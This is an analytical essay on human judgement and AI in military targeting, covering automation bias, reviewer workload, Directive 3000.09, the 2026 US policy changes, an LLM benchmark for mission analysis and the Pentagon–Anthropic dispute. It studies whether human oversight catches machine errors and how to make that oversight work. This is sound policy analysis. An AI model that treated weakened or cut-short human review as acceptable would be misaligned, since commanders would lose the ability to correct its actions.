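His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan in the 1980s for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from its advisory panel on computing because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. The software would depend on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change when it attacked, and no one could test the software under realistic conditions. Programmers made other military software reliable by repairing it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, but a nuclear war lasting 30–90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

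Parnas's objection is much weaker where the same kind of attack recurs. Iron Dome's engineers have had years of rocket fire to learn from, and Ukrainian drone makers can change their software between one week's attacks and the next. So his objection is strongest against automation meant for the opening hours of a war between major powers, when advocates of speed expect to gain the most.

Armies are also institutions, whose doctrine breaks operations into steps and whose staffs fill in standard forms, producing the regular data that software needs. Lindsay therefore expects automation to go furthest in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. In his 2026 essay, he attributes the American military's ability to use AI in Iran to decades of work on procedures. Maven's success in headquarters fits this account. Drones that home in on a moving truck fit it less well because a battlefield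 under jamming is disorderly, although the pilot has already reduced the problem to following one patch of an image. The theory could also be made to fit any success by calling the task orderly afterwards. To test it, researchers would have to rate how orderly various tasks are before anyone tries to automate them.

### Mission command when the network fails

Under mission command, superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. The idea is usually traced to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose generals could not send new orders quickly enough to control large forces. Jamming can also stop modern commanders from sending new orders in time.

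Suppose a company has orders to seize a bridge, and the enemy destroys it after the radios fail. A captain who knows that the purpose is to get a battalion across the river by dawn can look for a ford, while one who knows only the order can only wait for instructions that will not come. In terms of the strike formula, the commander has given the captain the values in advance, and the captain supplies the local facts. He can also revise the values. If he finds the ford full of refugees, he can work out that his commander would not want it shelled, although nobody mentioned refugees.

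However, Goldfarb and Lindsay note that when leaders can specify their judgement in advance, one decision can govern many cases, which encourages them to concentrate decisions at the top. When they cannot, people throughout the organisation have to make more judgements of their own. If the network goes down, an army that centralised because of its headquarters software may find that its junior officers have had little practice in making decisions.

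When forces lose their network connection, decisions have to be made locally, but not necessarily by a person. A drone's onboard computer can also make them, and drones in Ukraine already do this for the last seconds of flight. The machine has the advantage while the situation matches what its programmers foresaw, but a human commander has it when the plan has to change, for example because a bridge has been destroyed.

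Mission command also has drawbacks. Officers who cannot talk to one another may choose plans that conflict, and a captain may misunderstand the mission's purpose. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that spreading judgement more widely can make it less clear who is responsible and encourage second-guessing. In their account, junior leaders would also need to understand local politics, check the data behind a prediction and reprogram the system when it fails. They offer no evidence that armies can train enough people to do this.

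### Petrov and Ramos

Defenders of human judgement often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation for the false alarm is sunlight reflected from high clouds.

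Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so his superiors might have stopped a war even if he had reported an attack. Most of what he did was prediction by Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition, rather than a decision about values, because he used background knowledge to work out whether missiles were really coming. If false alarms happen one night in 1,000 and real attacks one night in 100,000, an alarm is false about 99 times in 100. A computer can do that calculation and follow a rule that requires radar confirmation. But the Soviet system did not properly account for what Petrov knew, and the designers of the next system may leave out something else.

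War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that operators on both sides of the Cold War overruled false alarms because they judged from experience that the machine's conclusion made no sense. It warns that automation can erode that experience, because people who no longer do a task themselves learn less about it. An operator in Petrov's position can catch a false alarm only if he knows enough to question the warning system.

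Ramos describes a case in which human judgement was wrong. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and had already taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

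His error was also one of prediction, because he valued his men's lives correctly but was wrong about who was there. Agreement between reports can mislead when they share a cause. If the chances were even beforehand and three independent reports agree, each from a source that is right four times in five, together they give 98 per cent confidence. If the second and third only repeat the assumption behind the first, confidence stays at 80 per cent. Ramos accepts that the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions.

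He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat on the ground, though he thinks it may work in the open ocean or at high altitude. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which. He also told his commander at once that the decision was his responsibility, and no weapon can accept responsibility. Both arguments are serious, but the 2009 incident does little to support the argument about context and is better evidence for giving officers more help from machines.

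Petrov's case shows that a human check can stop a machine's error, and Ramos's shows that an experienced leader with several sources can still be wrong, but neither shows how often this happens. Even if officers in Petrov's position made the right call only one time in twenty, there would be a 5 per cent chance that the single case on record was a success. Well-known cases are also unrepresentative, because people retell the story of the man who stopped a false alarm and rarely hear about routine alarms that operators handled badly without consequences. To compare people with machines, researchers would need data on all the alarms, including those that drew no attention.

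### Tired people and rules written in advance

The best reply to Goldfarb and Lindsay is that human judgement, even if valuable in principle, may be poor when an officer is frightened and has not slept. Lindsay's 2026 essay lists such mistakes, including an American cruiser's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which resulted from faulty intelligence. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge a large body of research on the obstacles to clear judgement. People can also be too suspicious of good advice from machines, a tendency called algorithm aversion that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied among West Point cadets.

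A commander can avoid some of this by setting *B* and *C* before the battle, so that human judgement still governs the attack but nobody has to exercise it in the last few seconds. He can consult lawyers, consider political consequences and write rules that apply equally to a calm crew and an angry one. Rules of engagement already do this for soldiers, and the captain of an Aegis ship does it for a machine when he sets the conditions for automatic fire.

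How far a commander can set a weapon's rules in advance depends on how many situations they have to cover. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is dark, whether civilians are near and whether a ceasefire is in force, can combine in 1,024 ways. A commander who spent one minute on each combination would need 17 hours. Twenty facts give more than a million combinations, which would take about two years of nonstop work. In practice, the commander would write rules for the common cases and tell the machine to hold fire in the rest. That is sensible at sea, where few cases fall outside the rules. In a city, the weapon might hardly ever fire, or its designers might use broad rules that cover cases they never thought about.

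*The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) describes judgement at the highest level as deciding what is "worth killing and dying for". A government can't delegate that decision to machines by writing better rules of engagement, because the rules depend on it.

### What the newest tests measure

Most staff work falls between firing a gun and choosing a war aim, and AI has improved quickly at such work since 2022. In the US Air Force's DASH-3 trial, the best program produced workable plans far more often than human staff did. The result suggests that machines can do more of the planning than many officers expected, though it doesn't contradict Goldfarb and Lindsay, who had classed planning as work for people and machines together.

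A harder test is to give software a confusing situation and ask it to identify the problem. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 study of language models in military decisions, argues that commercial benchmarks are poorly suited to military planning because it rarely has a single correct answer. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) addressed this difficulty by testing mission analysis, the stage when a staff sets out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan.

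Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 criteria for marking the briefs, each describing a requirement to meet or a mistake to avoid. In one scenario, American forces have to protect civilians in Cuba while also preparing plans for regime change that they may never carry out. A good brief has to explain that these tasks are in tension and that the forces must keep them apart, so that protecting civilians does not look like a pretext for regime change. Another AI model marked the briefs, after its marking had agreed with a panel of four planners at least as well as the planners agreed with one another.

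The best of twenty models got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that needed facts from several documents, and 33 per cent of those that a planner had to infer. The models did best on the mission's limits (72 per cent) and worst on the information the commander would need to make decisions (31 per cent). About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. Each brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes, such as treating an uncertain report as fact.

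This pattern fits the claim that machines do worse as judgement gets harder, but the test included no briefs by human staff, and a tired team of officers might also meet only a third of the inferred requirements. The scores are also not an upper limit for the models, which had to write within 3,000 words and mostly ran at medium reasoning effort.

The test also exposed a problem with setting values in advance. A content filter on Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, cut off every brief in one scenario and four out of five in another. The supplier had written its rules for millions of customers, and they blocked briefs that a planning staff needed. A commander who relies on such a model has to know whose values have been built into it.

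MA-Bench mainly bears on the distinction between prediction and judgement. Inferring that regime-change planning could damage a rescue mission involves predicting how other governments will react. Deciding how much that damage matters is judgement, and the commander's guidance and the marking scheme had largely settled that for the models. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* takes the 2026 war as a sign that AI is weaker at strategy than at operations. But the war is evidence of this only if the United States used AI to set its strategy; otherwise, people made the strategic mistakes without AI's help.

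Newer models make it harder to defend the 2018 paper's assumption that AI had no way to work out what people value, apart from simple experiments in closed settings. A language model trained on human writing can at least guess how a commander would rank two outcomes. If its guesses were good enough, the model could handle part of judgement as a prediction task, and the commander would be needed mainly to correct the predictions and take responsibility. Researchers could test this by asking commanders to rank outcomes in private, having a model predict the rankings from the commanders' written guidance, and repeating the exercise after the political situation had changed.

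## Whether human supervisors catch machine errors

If software does most of the predicting, the commander's main job is to notice when it is wrong. He may accept bad advice (automation bias), which lowers *r*, the share of errors he stops, or reject good advice (algorithm aversion), which raises *l*, the share of sound attacks lost to review. Most arguments for keeping a person in the loop assume that he will notice the software's errors.

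### What a reviewer needs

Proposals can face long delays even when a reviewer has enough hours to check them all. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes per proposal on average, with some taking much longer, and proposals arrive at random. At three an hour he is busy half the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of ten minutes before he starts on each one. At 4.8 an hour the wait is 40 minutes, and at 5.7 it is more than three hours, although he still has just enough time to review every proposal. A mobile launcher will be gone by then, so he will probably start cutting reviews short well before the work exceeds his capacity. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement risks becoming procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

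The officer also needs information that did not come from the software. If he sees only the image and the label, he can reject a bad target but cannot notice one that the software left out. War on the Rocks distinguishes this problem from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends.

The software that identifies a target may also report the result of the strike. If it mistakes a tractor for a launcher and then assesses the wreck, it may well report a destroyed launcher. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes this kind of feedback loop, in which commanders infer the effects of a strike from the data systems that informed it. The essay argues its case without measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

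Reviewers tend to lose skill at catching errors when the machine is reliable. An officer who reviews 50 proposals a day sees five mistakes a day if one in ten is wrong, but only one every 20 days if one in 1,000 is wrong. At the lower rate, he gets little practice in spotting mistakes and has good reason to expect the next proposal to be sound. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

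Finally, the officer needs the authority to refuse. People generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which may lead an officer in doubt to hold fire, but a headquarters that judges its staff by the number of strikes can reverse that incentive. War on the Rocks treats this as a problem of institutions rather than software, because doctrine and evaluation criteria determine whether officers see judgement as a duty or as an obstacle. Seniority also matters, since the warnings about the school at Minab did no good if, as CNN's sources said, senior commanders could bypass them.

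### Who follows wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the first large experiment on automation bias in a military setting, a 2022 survey of 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from what the researchers described as an algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

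People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. People seem to trust AI more when they know a little about it and become more selective when they know a lot. Confidence in their own ability also mattered. People who had failed every practice round changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. These rates combine good and bad advice, so they measure how much people relied on the machine, not how often it misled them.

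The 2026 paper by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds and the civilians in 9 per cent, including rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent.

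The paper reports that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that distrust was the more common failure. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because the cadets' total of 516 rounds seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed a correct answer and there was nothing to change. That total is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions ≈ 524).

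The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds and changed their answer in about 29 of them. If they were initially wrong as often as they were during practice (23 per cent), they needed correcting about 59 times and accepted the correction about half the time. This rough estimate suggests they were much better at resisting the machine's errors than at using its advice to correct their own.

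Training may explain the difference in automation bias between the cadets and the civilians, but the researchers say they cannot prove this. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores. However, the cadets were volunteers, they were not serving officers, and the two surveys were three years apart.

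The design also made mistakes easier to catch, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst using Maven, by contrast, sees the software's yellow box when he first looks at the picture. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert. A reviewer of an incomplete target list would make this kind of error.

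### Soldiers who distrust software

Experienced personnel may be more likely to reject a machine's output than to defer to it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. Giving them more detail eliminated the difference.

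The researchers found no automation bias, while reports on Lavender describe people approving its targets in 20 seconds. Both accounts can be true, because the study shows whether participants trusted software or a colleague more, but not how many wrong targets they would have caught. A soldier can trust software less than a colleague and still approve nearly every target from either. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, cautions that this is one study with clear limitations, but he also criticises legal scholars for assuming that officers defer to machines without testing that assumption.

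Other military research is less informative. In 2024, Australian researchers had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) reports that the labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where participants relied on what they could see for themselves. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and left people some control. Their answers contradict the idea that officers defer to machines without thinking, but officers may behave differently when they use these systems.

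### When a person makes the machine worse

Most research on people working with AI comes from outside the armed forces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, so that results from different tasks, such as medical diagnosis and sorting pictures, can be compared.

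People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, which is close to the arrangement that armed forces promise.

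One set of experiments reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues shows the pattern in two tasks at which the AI alone scored 73 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

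The earlier formula for the value of review supports the same conclusion if every wrong decision counts equally, because a supervisor must be more discriminating when the machine is more accurate. If a machine is 90 per cent accurate and a reviewer catches half of its errors, review reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if he refuses fewer than one in 18 sound proposals. If the machine is 99 per cent accurate, he must refuse fewer than about one in 200.

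However, these experiments mostly scored accuracy or quality, and a team that makes more mistakes can still be the better choice if its mistakes are less harmful. If a machine proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are errors, a reviewer who stops 50 of the errors but also refuses 90 sound targets lowers the number of correct decisions from 900 to 860. Yet if a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a sound one does good, the reviewer has prevented harm equal to the benefit of 450 sound strikes while giving up 90. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason not to assume that human approval improves accuracy, but it is a poor argument against human approval of lethal force.

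The experiments are also more than three years old, and few of them involved writing plans or other open-ended work, where combinations of people and software tended to do better. Software has since outperformed human staff in some military planning tests, such as the US Air Force's DASH-3. Giving a person the final decision may therefore reduce accuracy in more military work now than when the experiments were run.

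### The airliner over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes to decide. He ordered his crew to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

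Aegis supplied the aircraft's height and transponder signal, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was, and under stress they misread correct data. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner but the crew rejected its output. That account overstates what Aegis did. Better displays might have helped the crew more than greater trust in the system.

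The error was the reverse of the one made in 2003 by the Patriot crew, who believed a computer that was wrong. An automatic mode set to fire only at fast, low objects would have ignored a climbing airliner, but one set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and did not answer the radio might have shot it down sooner. A fair comparison has to compare a machine with particular settings to a real crew in combat, which has its own error rate.

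### A check that only costs time

A reviewer who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones does not make a force more careful. Suppose he refuses one proposal in ten at random. Out of 1,000 proposals with 100 errors, he approves 900, of which about 90 are errors, so one strike in ten is still wrong. His review also takes time and blocks about 90 sound strikes. The force may even become more reckless, because programmers and commanders take more risks when they expect him to catch errors. Kahn adds that insisting on human control can increase the load on people already under stress, which makes accidents more likely.

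When a human reviewer cannot check a machine's decisions properly, advocates of automation conclude that the force should drop the check, and their opponents conclude that it should give him what he needs to do the job. Either can be right, depending on what a person could find out in the time available. An officer with seven seconds before a missile arrives can learn almost nothing beyond what the radar shows, whereas an analyst with an hour to check a building can find a recent photograph and see a playground. Removing the analyst would save an hour that the force could have spared. Cutting his review to 20 seconds would remove most of its value while making it appear that a person was still in control.

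The division of work may matter more than the amount of supervision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the machine only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better, instead of having the human and the machine both make the whole decision. In a targeting cell, for example, software could search the images while people check who lives in the building. But only three of the 106 experiments they reviewed tried such a fixed division, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

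### Making the check real

Some evidence supports training. The cadets were less easily misled than civilians and paid more attention to whether advice deserved trust. When the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often as when the source was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to civilians of the same age. Kahn thinks armed forces are well placed to build on this because they control how their people train and which systems they may use. But the experiment compared two groups at one moment and did not train anyone. The cadets also showed no sign of being better at accepting correct advice.

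Explaining the software's advice is a popular remedy, but the results are mixed. More detail made the Israeli personnel as willing to approve a strike on software's advice as on a colleague's, and the researchers report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. Across the earlier civilian experiments, neither explanations nor displays of the machine's confidence significantly improved results. An explanation may also convince users when the advice is wrong. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Requiring analysts to record their own identification before the software shows its label would be one simple way to do that.

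Slower modes for doubtful targets would focus reviewers' limited time where it is most useful. In the earlier example, reviewing all 1,000 proposals for ten minutes each took 167 staff hours and stopped 80 of the 100 errors. Suppose the software flags 200 proposals as doubtful, and these contain 80 of the errors. Spending ten minutes on each of those and 20 seconds on each of the rest would take 38 hours and stop 66 errors, on the same assumptions about what reviewers catch. That is about four-fifths of the benefit of the full review for less than a quarter of the staff time.

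Software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and such errors would go to the quick review. The flag should therefore also depend on facts unrelated to the software's confidence, such as the age of the imagery or the number of people living nearby. None of these experiments tested a slow mode of this kind. The nearest evidence is that the cadets responded to information about how much to trust their source.

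Another proposal is to limit the area and time in which a weapon can search on its own. If two harmless vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, a weapon that searches 50 square kilometres for three hours will come across 300 of them, while one confined to 5 square kilometres for half an hour will come across five. If the software mistakes one in 100 of these vehicles for a tank, the expected number of wrong attacks falls from 3 to 0.05.

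The limits reduce the number of real tanks the weapon finds by the same factor, unless the commander chooses a place and time in which tanks are common and civilians rare. So the limits improve the ratio of correct attacks to mistaken ones only if someone has good information about the area. They also ensure that this information is recent. The case for them rests on this reasoning and on experience such as that with the Patriot missile system in 2003, not on controlled trials.

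Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany consider limits on permitted harm. They worry that even accurate software will increase destruction, since armies have often spared lawful targets only because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them all. One option is to presume a software-assisted strike unlawful if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, and another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would leave less to a hurried reviewer's discretion. Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical, and acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

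AI agents are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. An officer who approves only an agent's final output could miss what it did along the way, so a headquarters that delegates command tasks to agents would need to restrict which systems they can reach.

Whatever remedy a force adopts, it can measure whether its reviewers catch errors by mixing proposals it knows to be wrong into the normal flow and counting how many the reviewers stop. It would need a safeguard to ensure that nobody acts on these proposals. Repeating the test at different workloads would show how quickly *r* falls as proposals arrive faster, and adding proposals known to be sound would let the force measure *l*. The test would cost much less than the weapons it governs, and it would give both sides of the dispute a measurement to use in their arguments.

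## What American and allied doctrine says about human control

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, sets out how the Pentagon develops, tests and fields them. It does not require human reviewers. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which prepares briefings for the US Congress. The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023.

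### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule in the US Department of Defense's directive is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the directive, the department neither defines "appropriate" nor requires a person to approve each attack. The appropriate judgment may be the decision to switch a Phalanx gun to automatic, or to launch a tank-seeking weapon over a particular valley.

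Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the 2023 version of the directive, told Breaking Defense and other outlets at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". An article in Lawfare says the opposite belief is widespread, even inside the Pentagon. Horowitz later told Schneider that the directive covers only how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Whether a person makes the decision to use force depends on separate guidance, which military lawyers write to fit the law of war.

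What the directive does impose is scrutiny. Suppose a company offers a drone that flies to an area and attacks tanks. If the operator always picks out a particular tank formation, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no special approval. If it can attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, and three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before anyone fields it. Before fielding, they have to verify that:

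- testers have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in ways nobody intended;
- its operators have adequate training and can easily understand its controls;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

The drone must also keep to the area and time that its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to meet requires a new review. This requirement could be a handicap in a war that changes as fast as Ukraine's.

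But the directive makes exceptions where the case for speed is strongest. A supervised weapon needs no senior review if it defends a base or a crewed ship from sudden or massed attack and fires only at objects such as missiles. A drone that dives at a truck its pilot has marked also needs no senior review, because it is semi-autonomous. In an urgent case, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review. The directive does not apply to cyber operations, the starting point of The Cipher Brief's argument for taking people out of the cycle. American commanders can still impose stricter rules, as they did on the Army's Patriot batteries in 2003, but no general policy requires a sailor to approve every shot at an incoming missile.

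It is hard to say how demanding the reviews are in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) found the department no more forthcoming.

### Attempts to change the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for controllable AI. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop can do both without approving anything beforehand. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best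 guide to its policy.

In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He was worried about friendly fire, and about incidents that could lead other countries to restrict American access to their bases and airspace. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. This is a good point, and the usual calculation of errors leaves it out. If one mistaken attack can lose the United States the use of an airfield, an enemy who cannot stop the weapon may still benefit from misdirecting it.

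Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would put the directive's review process into law and set out in more detail what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in or shut it down, and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses, which would help with the lack of error data described earlier. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Otherwise the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

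A strict reading of the requirement that operators can step in would rule out a drone that continues its attack after jamming has cut the link, although this is where autonomy has proved most useful in Ukraine. A looser reading might accept a timer that ends the attack if the drone has not found its target. The draft also relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

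### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine, which is separate from the weapons directive, covers how American forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, and Bloomberg obtained it and described it in June in a report that NDTV republished.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes present practice as human in the loop and predicts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This wording is conditional but unusually direct for an official American document.

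The same writers say that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but they do not provide any. They also warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting includes the warning that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area. A commander who answers for an attack that software started needs enough time and information to stop it, but Bloomberg's account does not mention a standard for either.

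Asked about the document, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future. But even for the present, the statement's accuracy depends on what "critical" and "AI" mean. Nobody has said which decisions are critical. A Phalanx in automatic mode chooses its own targets, so the claim about AI is true only if the Phalanx's older type of software doesn't count as AI.

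Some of the expected changes would help human reviewers rather than replace them. AI could check whether data from several sensors agree. Targeting experts also hope that software will check target lists against public maps, with a person looking into any mismatch. Such a check might have flagged the school at Minab.

### The debate in Britain and NATO

British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor. The American directive contains no such requirement, so dropping it would bring Britain closer to the American position. Al Carns is asking that commanders be allowed to remove the human when necessary, not that they do so routinely.

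The main reason on record for reducing human control is that adversaries are expected to do so. "Our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop," one defence official told the Financial Times. Semafor also points to Ukrainian drones that can choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. There is less evidence than that suggests for drones that search on their own, but jamming is still the better reason, because Russia could jam drones even if it kept a person in every decision of its own.

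Semafor doesn't name the other NATO members debating similar changes or give their arguments. It quotes a senior American special operations officer who said troops had to be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

### What the Anthropic dispute says about military need

The most public dispute over these rules was between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon began to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to remove its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. By October a US appeals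 court had upheld Anthropic's blacklisting, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

Horowitz does not think the Pentagon had a weapon that needed Claude. He told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of large language models in autonomous weapons, and that this was one reason the Pentagon was not using them that way or planning to. He also complained that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. The drones that most need autonomy are those that have lost their radio link, and they cannot reach a large model in a data centre.

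The government said it needed control over its own tools. The June memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American troops depend on. Any army could reasonably have this worry, and it would apply equally to software for ordering spare parts. So the dispute is evidence that the Pentagon wants to decide for itself how much human control to keep, but it is very weak evidence that reducing human control would help it fight better.

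### Will adversaries drop human control?

Officials in both countries rely on a prediction about their opponents but offer little public evidence for it. The White House memorandum asserts that competitors use AI and autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but names no country, weapon or incident. The British official quoted by the Financial Times gave no example either, at least in the part Semafor relays. The American targeting doctrine, as Bloomberg quotes it, refers only to adversaries' advances in AI, which a country can make while keeping a person in charge of every strike.

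Governments may have better evidence that they cannot publish, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex. The best public evidence is probably Russia's apparent use of some drones that search for targets by themselves, but jamming explains this use at least as well as indifference to oversight does.

Even if the prediction is right and an opponent drops human approval, it doesn't follow that the United States or Britain should too. If dropping approval makes a force fight better whatever its opponent does, officials can make that case directly. If the extra errors outweigh the time saved, an opponent who drops approval is harming himself, and there is no reason to copy him. His choice should change the decision only if approval is worth keeping while he keeps it but not once he drops it. That could happen in missile defence, for instance, where an enemy who automates his attacks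 leaves the defender less time to respond.

The table shows a case of this kind, with invented values for one side. The other side faces the same choice.

| | Opponent keeps approval | Opponent drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 3 | 0 |
| Drop approval | 2 | 1 |

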